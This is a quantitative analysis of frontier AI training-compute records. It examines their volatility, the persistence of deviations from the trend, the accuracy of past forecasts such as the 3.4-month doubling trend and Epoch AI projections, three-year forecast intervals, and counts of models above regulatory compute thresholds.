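In absolute terms, the AI record is at least twice as volatile as the supercomputer record and three to five times as volatile as most of the price series. Relative to its growth, however, its volatility is within the hardware range.

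A simple model shows where its ratio comes from. Suppose the record jumps by a fixed amount in a share p of years and stays still in the rest. The ratio is then

√((1 − p) / p)

If every jump were the same size, jumps in six years out of ten would give a ratio of 0.82, almost the same as the figure without the two programs. The AI record's volatility therefore comes more from the uneven timing of its roughly tenfold jumps than from differences in their size. The supercomputer record rose in 26 of its 32 years, which would give a ratio of only 0.48 with equal jumps, so its jumps must have varied much more in size.

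Training compute also roughly fits the pattern that faster-improving technologies are more volatile. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line relation between the two predicts a volatility of 0.47 OOM for a series growing at 0.61 OOM per year, close to the observed 0.51. Their alternative fit, on logarithmic scales, predicts only 0.28. Both predictions are extrapolations, since the fastest-improving technology in their sample, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.36 OOM per year. Their sample also measures costs, while training compute grows partly because spending grows.

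### How little ten changes establish

If the yearly changes were independent and followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for the volatility would run from 0.35 to 0.93 OOM. The ratio could then be from about 0.6 to 1.5, even if the average growth rate were known exactly. That range includes steady progress like that of hard disks and progress much more erratic than that of supercomputers. The interval for the average growth rate would run from 1.8x to 9.4x per year. These intervals are approximate, because the changes clearly don't follow a bell curve: a record can't decrease.

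The ratio also depends on release dates. Google announced Gemini Ultra on December 6, 2023. If it had done so four weeks later, a version of GPT-4 would have held the record at the end of 2023. Growth would have been split more evenly between 2023 and 2024, and the ratio would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.70.

The uncertain value for 2019 has little effect on the volatility, which stays between 0.51 and 0.53 OOM across that value's range. A different estimate for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar would matter more. Lyzhov's 2021 analysis, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimates AlphaStar's training compute at 2.0e23 FLOP, based on 12 agents that each trained for 44 days on 32 boards of chips at 33% utilisation. If AlphaStar held the 2019 record at that level, the volatility would rise to 0.58 OOM and the ratio to 0.94.

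Other records also depend on weak estimates. Epoch AI grades its compute estimate for Gemini Ultra as Speculative, though the true error may be smaller than that grade implies. GPT-4 has the same grade, but *Compute-intensive models* separately calculates an interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP for it, which is only a little more than a factor of two either way.

Even a modest overestimate of Gemini Ultra's compute would change the pattern. Meta reported the 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, so the record at the end of 2024 was at least that high. If Gemini Ultra used 2e25 FLOP, part of the jump attributed to 2023 happened in 2024, and 2024 was not a flat year. Like sampling noise, an error in one year's record shifts two successive changes in opposite directions, which tends to inflate the volatility and can make deviations seem to fade.

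### Do jumps fade?

Deviations in training compute could either persist or fade. The V100's jump in speed was permanent because later chips built on it. Developers set a separate training budget for every model, however, and they do not have to match another developer's expensive project. But some effects of a large project last, since the developer keeps the chips and the engineering experience, and competitors may spend more if the model succeeds.

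On the early estimates, AlphaGo Zero is the clearest test. This October 2017 model used about 32 times as much training compute as GNMT, the largest earlier model apart from AlphaGo Master. That put it 1.6 orders of magnitude above a line fitted to the yearly records without the two Go programs. The line reached AlphaGo Zero's level of compute by mid-2020.

Later models' training compute did not grow from AlphaGo Zero's level. Lyzhov estimated that AlphaStar, published two years later, used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and that Meena used slightly less, at 1.8e23 FLOP. If training compute followed a random walk with drift, the expected record in May 2020 would have been about 8e24 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.1e23 FLOP, 1.4 orders of magnitude less.

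This suggests that deviations fade, but not decisively. Over 2.6 years, the shocks in such a random walk would add up to a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 OOM, depending on which volatility from the table applies, so GPT-3 was only 1.4 to 1.7 standard deviations below the forecast. AlphaGo Zero is also an obvious choice for the test because it was so extreme, and extreme cases are usually followed by less extreme ones. On Epoch AI's current estimate of 6.5e20 FLOP, it had no lead that could fade.

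xAI's Grok 3 provides a more recent case. Its estimated 4.6e26 FLOP put it about 0.7 OOM above the line in February 2025. By September 2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4, at almost the same level, and it was 0.2 OOM below the line. This lead may have faded only on paper, because few developers disclosed their training compute in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's almost 1e27 FLOP would add about 0.3 OOM to the record.

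The results are similar for the whole series. The table compares straight-line fits to the AI and supercomputer records. A Durbin–Watson statistic near 2 means that deviations do not persist.

| Record series | Growth (OOM per year) | Scatter (OOM) | Scatter in years of growth | Durbin–Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2015 to 2025, without the two programs | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| AI, 2015 to 2025, with the early AlphaGo Zero estimate | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
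| Supercomputers, 1993 to 2013 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Supercomputers, 2013 to 2025 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Without the two programs, there is no sign that deviations from the AI trend line last. Successive yearly changes have a correlation of −0.49, almost exactly the −0.5 expected from one-year noise around a fixed line. With the early AlphaGo Zero estimate, the correlation is −0.15, close to the zero expected from a random walk. The Durbin–Watson statistic of 1.5 is also hard to interpret, because a random walk with only 11 values would typically produce about 1.2.

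As with supercomputers, some of the return to the trend line is mechanical. The AI record's residual shrinks by 0.59 OOM for each year without a new record because the trend keeps rising, regardless of what happens to smaller projects.

Changes over two years can also help distinguish a random walk from one-year noise around a fixed line. Without the two Go programs, yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.51 OOM. For two-year changes, it should be √2 times as large in a random walk, or 0.72 OOM, but still 0.51 OOM with one-year noise. The measured value is 0.31 OOM if the two-year periods start in 2015 and 0.63 OOM if they start in 2016, so the same data can support either model depending on the starting year.

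Epoch AI's projection from GPT-3 to later models also doesn't show whether compute follows a random walk or a fixed line. Projecting growth of 4x to 5x per year from GPT-3 gave figures close to the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. But GPT-3 was close to the trend, so a random-walk forecast and a fixed-line forecast would have started from nearly the same level of compute.

### Shocks to the growth rate

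A deviation can also affect growth itself. Suppose the yearly growth μ changes over time:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ(t) + n(t)

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + w(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of compute, n(t) is a shock to its level and w(t) is a shock to its growth rate. A single positive w(t) makes compute grow faster in every later year, so its effect on compute keeps increasing. Even if shocks to the level faded completely, shocks to the growth rate could still shift the trend.

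The published slopes look somewhat like this. Epoch AI found that frontier compute grew 6.9x per year in data up to June 2020 and 4.2x per year after 2018. The growth rate therefore fell by 0.22 OOM per year, from 0.84 to 0.62. The midpoints of the two periods are about six years apart. If independent yearly shocks caused the fall, each would typically have changed the growth rate by about 0.09 OOM per year.

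Growth in the top supercomputer speed slowed by about as much as growth in record AI training compute. The supercomputer rate fell by 43% after 2013, from 0.28 to 0.16 OOM per year. The AI rate fell by 40%, from 0.97 OOM per year for records between June 2012 and September 2016 to 0.59 for the yearly records from 2015 to 2025. The early AI rate comes from a line through only ten models, two of which also hold records in the later series, so the match may be a coincidence.

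Some of the variation in AI growth rates is noise. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.4x per year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Over such a short period, measured growth could slow or accelerate sharply even if the true rate stayed constant. Changes in how models are selected for the database could also explain some of the slowdown at the frontier.

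The main published analyses do not test whether deviations last. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends to different periods and groups, and Epoch AI compared different shapes for the trend. A jump in the trend could represent one permanent shock, but testing for a jump does not show whether ordinary deviations fade.

A formal test would need far more yearly data. The simple correlation test would need about 30 yearly changes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one-year noise around a fixed line from a random walk. If half of each deviation faded every five years, the correlation between successive changes would be only −0.06, and the same test would need more than 1,800 years of data.

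## How wrong can a forecast of the largest training run be?

Forecasts of the largest training run have missed by 0.1 to more than 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) within about three years. Most of the large errors came from assuming that an unusually fast growth rate would last. Each error below is the base-10 logarithm of forecast compute divided by actual compute, so a positive error means the forecast was too high.

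### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months, soon predicted far more compute than models actually used. Lohn and Musser's 2022 CSET report extended the trend line, with compute measured in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64e19 FLOP, or a day's work for a machine performing 1e15 operations per second. The line predicted a model trained with 20,000 petaFLOPS-days in May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 used 3,640, so the prediction was too high by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM).

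By August 2021, a little over three years after OpenAI published the trend, the trend line had reached 100 times GPT-3's compute. CSET knew of no major increase in model size between GPT-3 and October 2021, so the error had grown to about 2 OOM. At the end of 2021, the trend line was at just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9e25 FLOP. The largest training run by then had used 2.0e24 FLOP, so the error had fallen to 1.6 OOM.

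These errors would have been larger if the forecasts had started from the latest record instead of the fitted line. AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) was estimated at the time to have used about 2.1e23 FLOP. Doubling that every 3.4 months gives 1.2e26 FLOP by GPT-3's release, an error of +2.6 OOM. Both forecasts use the same growth rate, so the starting point alone added 1.9 OOM to the error.

### A limit set by cost

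Lohn and Musser argued that the trend would have to break within two or three years, if it had not done so already. At Google's advertised prices, a petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million to train at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would have cost more than the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion US fusion laboratory, and by June 2026 more than the US economy produces in a year.

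Even if the compute available per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost of training would have passed US GDP only slightly later, in May 2027. Chip supply would have become a limit at about the same time. By December 2025, a single model would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years, and a tenfold error in the estimated number of chips would have moved that date by only a year.

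The argument holds despite such large errors because the trend was so fast. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows tenfold in 11 months, so a tenfold error in the limit shifts the date by 11 months. At 4.5x per year, the same error would shift the date by a year and a half, so cost limits are less useful for dating the end of today's slower trend.

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling trend would not continue. Extended to July 2025, it reaches 4.8e29 FLOP, about 3 orders of magnitude above Grok 4. They were less accurate in expecting progress to depend much more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute. The compute used in the largest training run rose about 250-fold between the end of 2021 and Grok 4, or 4.8x per year.

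Their report also contains a forecast that came close. They defined GPT-4 as a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days (3.9e25 FLOP), equivalent to 7,600 chips running for a year. The real GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP and, by the leaked figures, about 6,500 chip-years. The error was +0.3 OOM, but this accuracy was partly luck, because they had not tried to predict how large GPT-4 would be.

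Lohn found in 2023 that growth in frontier training compute had slowed after about 2017, and the slower rate predicted later growth well. The average compute of the ten largest models kept growing by a little over 4x per year until September 2025.

Lohn also cited the lengthening gaps between GPT models, which are harder to judge. If the gap had doubled again, the next generation would have arrived 2,000 days after GPT-4, in September 2028. GPT-5 arrived after fewer than 900 days. But GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, and by December 2026, more than 1,300 days after GPT-4, no OpenAI model was known to have used 68 times as much compute as GPT-4.

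### Projecting from GPT-3

In 2024, Epoch AI tested its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x to 5x per year gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release and 4e25 to 8e25 FLOP by Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. The estimates for the two models, 2e25 and 5e25 FLOP, both fall within these ranges.

This was a fit in hindsight, because the 4x to 5x rates came from data that included the models being predicted. With data only up to June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. The table projects all four rates from GPT-3, using the more exact estimate of 3.1e23 FLOP, and extends them to Grok 4 and to December 5, 2026, with errors in OOM in brackets.

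| Growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 (2.1e25 FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (5.0e25) | Grok 4, July 2025 (5e26) | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | 8.0e24 (−0.42) | 1.9e25 (−0.43) | 1.2e26 (−0.62) | 6.1e26 |
| 4x | 1.5e25 (−0.15) | 4.1e25 (−0.08) | 3.7e26 (−0.13) | 2.6e27 |
| 5x | 2.8e25 (+0.12) | 9.0e25 (+0.26) | 1.2e27 (+0.37) | 1.1e28 |
| 6.9x | 6.9e25 (+0.52) | 2.8e26 (+0.75) | 6.1e27 (+1.08) | 9.2e28 |

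The 4x projection did well on Grok 4, which Epoch AI had not seen when it chose the rate, but this is only one successful forecast.

Someone forecasting in 2020 how large the largest run would be would naturally have used the frontier growth rate of 6.9x per year, and after five years the forecast would have been too high by a factor of 12. Even the lower end of the confidence interval, 5.9x per year, gives 2.7e27 FLOP by July 2025, which is 0.7 OOM too high. The interval covered uncertainty about the growth rate but assumed the rate would stay constant, and it later fell.

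A forecast using the geometric mean of the two rates, 4.7x, would have been much better, missing Grok 4 by only 0.2 OOM. But that is because one rate was too low and the other too high by similar amounts, which nobody could have known in 2020.

### Has the frontier fallen below the line?

The 4x and 5x projections reach 2.6e27 and 1.1e28 FLOP in December 2026. The largest run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary was still Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude below the projections. Counting GPT-6 Astra narrows the gap to between 0.4 and 1.0 orders of magnitude.

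The training compute figure for GPT-6 Astra is speculative. Bhatia puts it at more than 50 million times GPT-1's 1.8e19 operations, or more than 9e26. This may be an outside estimate, since Bhatia's figure for GPT-4 matches Epoch AI's, which is an outside estimate with a wide margin of error.

The hardware makes a total of 1e27 operations plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The GPUs were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, and each can perform about 2.25e15 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 7.8e24 operations per day and reach 1e27 in about 130 days. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the run would take between 100 and 170 days, which is close to the estimated length of GPT-4.5's training run.

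The gap exists either because the frontier has fallen below the trend line or because some developer has trained a larger model without disclosing its compute.

GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, and most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, which favours the first explanation. But a shortage of chips cannot be the whole reason. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that global capacity has grown about 3.3x per year since 2022. If the largest run had grown at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.7e27 FLOP by December 2026, slightly above the 4x projection. Any shortfall would therefore have to come from how developers divided their chips between training runs and other uses.

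The second explanation is possible because few recent leading models have a compute estimate. Outside guesses are too speculative to show whether it is correct. The 0.6 OOM revision to the guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the 4x projection.

Data centre sizes limit how large a secret run could be. By Lee's figure, the largest site in December 2025 could complete 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. At that rate, the 4x projection of 2.6e27 FLOP would take about six months. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double the rate by the end of 2026, which would cut the time to about three months, so a secret run of that size is feasible. The 5x projection of 1.1e28 FLOP would take about 13 months even at the higher rate, so it is probably too high unless a developer combined several sites or used faster number formats.

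The gap in December 2026 is also not unusual for a time between records. Just before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest known run was still Gemini Ultra, and the 4x and 5x projections were 0.6 and 1.1 OOM above it. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP, fell between the two projections. Epoch AI's original checks could not show such gaps because they compared the trend line with new records on their release dates. One large release could close the present gap in the same way. If none appears during 2027, the case for a real slowdown will be much stronger.

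### A three-year forecast, worked twice

The plausible range of a three-year forecast depends heavily on whether deviations from the trend fade. Both forecasts below use the largest known run at the end of each year from 2015 to 2025, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, to predict the record at the end of 2028.

A fixed line through the 11 records rises by 0.59 OOM per year and reaches 1.7e28 FLOP at the end of 2028. The scatter around it is 0.335 OOM. The target year is 8 years from the middle of the data, and the squared distances of the 11 years from the middle add up to 110. The standard deviation of the forecast error is therefore

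0.335 × √(1 + 1/11 + 8²/110) = 0.43 OOM

A random walk starts from Grok 4's 5.0e26 FLOP and adds the average yearly growth of 0.61 OOM three times, which gives 3.4e28 FLOP. The yearly volatility is 0.51 OOM, estimated from 10 changes, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is

0.51 × √(3 + 3²/10) = 1.0 OOM

With so few observations, a 90% prediction interval extends 1.83 standard deviations in each direction, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution whose standard deviation is known exactly.

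| | Fixed line | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level, end of 2025 (FLOP) | 3.1e26 | 5.0e26 |
| Central forecast, end of 2028 (FLOP) | 1.7e28 | 3.4e28 |
| 90% prediction interval (FLOP) | 2.8e27 to 1.1e29 | 5e26 to 2.3e30 |
| Top of interval divided by bottom | about 40 | about 4,600 |
| Standard error of the growth rate (OOM per year) | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Share of forecast variance due to the growth rate | 35% | 23% |

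The central forecasts differ by only a factor of 2. Most of that difference exists because Grok 4 was above the trend line at the end of 2025, and only the random walk carries that gap forward.

An error in the estimated growth rate affects the two forecasts differently. For the fixed line, a wrong slope tilts the line around the middle of the data, in 2020, so the forecast error grows with the distance from that year. A standard error of 0.032 OOM per year becomes 0.26 OOM over 8 years. For the random walk, the forecast error grows with the distance from the latest record, and a standard error of 0.16 OOM per year becomes 0.48 OOM over 3 years.

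The growth rate estimated from the same data is five times less precise under the random walk than under the fixed line. All 11 records help to locate the fixed line because deviations from it fade. Under the random walk, deviations last, so the estimate depends only on the first and last records, and every shock in between has permanently moved the last one. Over a ten-year forecast, the standard deviation would rise to 0.6 OOM for the fixed line and 2.3 OOM for the random walk. Uncertainty about the growth rate would account for 65% of the variance for the fixed line and 50% for the random walk.

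Past forecasts made in the same way had errors between these two extremes. Each forecast in the table uses only the records available at the end of its starting year.

| Forecast | Fixed line, error (OOM) | Random walk, error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | −0.93 | −0.46 |
| 2021 to 2024 | −0.03 | +0.46 |
| 2022 to 2025 | −0.58 | −0.62 |

The root-mean-square error is 0.6 OOM for the fixed line and 0.5 OOM for the random walk. The fixed line's interval may therefore be too narrow, and the random walk's too wide. But this is weak evidence, because there are only three forecasts, they overlap, and the earliest fixed line was fitted to only six records.

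The extremes of the random walk's interval are also unrealistic. The lower end is the present record, which cannot fall. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, at a rate of 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month, would have to train one model for about 40 years to reach the upper end. It would need almost two years to reach even the top of the fixed line's interval. Physical limits therefore rule out far more of the random walk's range than of the fixed line's.

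The first year of both forecasts is nearly over. The fixed line predicts a record of 1.2e27 FLOP at the end of 2026, and the random walk predicts 2.0e27. GPT-6 Astra used almost 1e27 FLOP, which is close to the fixed line's prediction and well within the random walk's range. The fixed line's prediction is less than half the 4x projection from GPT-3, mainly because it describes the record standing at the end of a year, which is often many months old, whereas the projection starts on the day a new record appeared.

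Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what follows GPT-6 Astra. With similar chips, utilisation and training time, a training run on all 400,000 would use almost 4e27 FLOP. The fixed line reaches 4.5e27 FLOP at the end of 2027.

### Counting the models above a threshold

Some forecasts estimate how many large models there will be instead of how large the largest will be. Regulators need these forecasts because some rules apply only above a fixed amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The number of models above a threshold depends on how compute is distributed among models below the frontier as well as on the frontier.

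In its 2025 projections, Epoch AI first calculates the size of each future year's largest training run from investment, hardware price-performance and training time. It then estimates the compute of the other models by shifting the historical distribution of residuals so that its top matches the largest run. It adjusts the upper end of this distribution using a separate forecast of how many models will use more than 10% of the largest run's compute. Finally, it draws as many models from the distribution as it expects that year and counts those above the compute threshold.

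A simplified example shows why the spread matters. Suppose that 100 notable models come out in a year and that their log compute follows a bell curve. The largest will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the largest run is held fixed, a narrower spread lifts all the other models towards it:

| Threshold | Models above it, scatter of 1.3 OOM | Models above it, scatter of 1.8 OOM |
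|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM below the largest run | 4 | 3 |
| 3 OOM below the largest run | 42 | 20 |

The spread hardly changes the number of models above a threshold near the frontier, but it doubles the number above the lower threshold. An error in forecasting the largest run also affects these counts. With a spread of 1.8 orders of magnitude, 13 models would exceed the lower threshold instead of 20 if the largest run were 0.5 orders of magnitude smaller than expected.

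Epoch AI's sensitivity tests show a similar pattern for a threshold of 1e26 FLOP. The number of models near the largest run matters a great deal at first, when 1e26 is close to the frontier, but hardly matters by 2030, because Epoch AI expects 1e26 FLOP to be average for a notable model by then. The shape of the distribution and the total number of models matter throughout, while hardware efficiency and training time have little effect.

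In the median scenario, the number of notable models above 1e26 FLOP rises from 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The assumed cost of the computing cluster for the largest run differs 33-fold between these two scenarios, from $30 billion to $1 trillion, but the number of models is also varied. The first run above 1e28 FLOP, a threshold nearer the future frontier, comes in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative one.

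Epoch AI also tested the method on past data, extrapolating training compute directly. Forecasts from 2022 of how many new models would exceed each of four high compute thresholds in 2024 were off by 5 models on average, and forecasts from 2019 were off by 8.5.

Nobody outside the companies yet knows whether about 30 models will have passed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level, so the count could be lower than projected even if the largest run is close to the trend.
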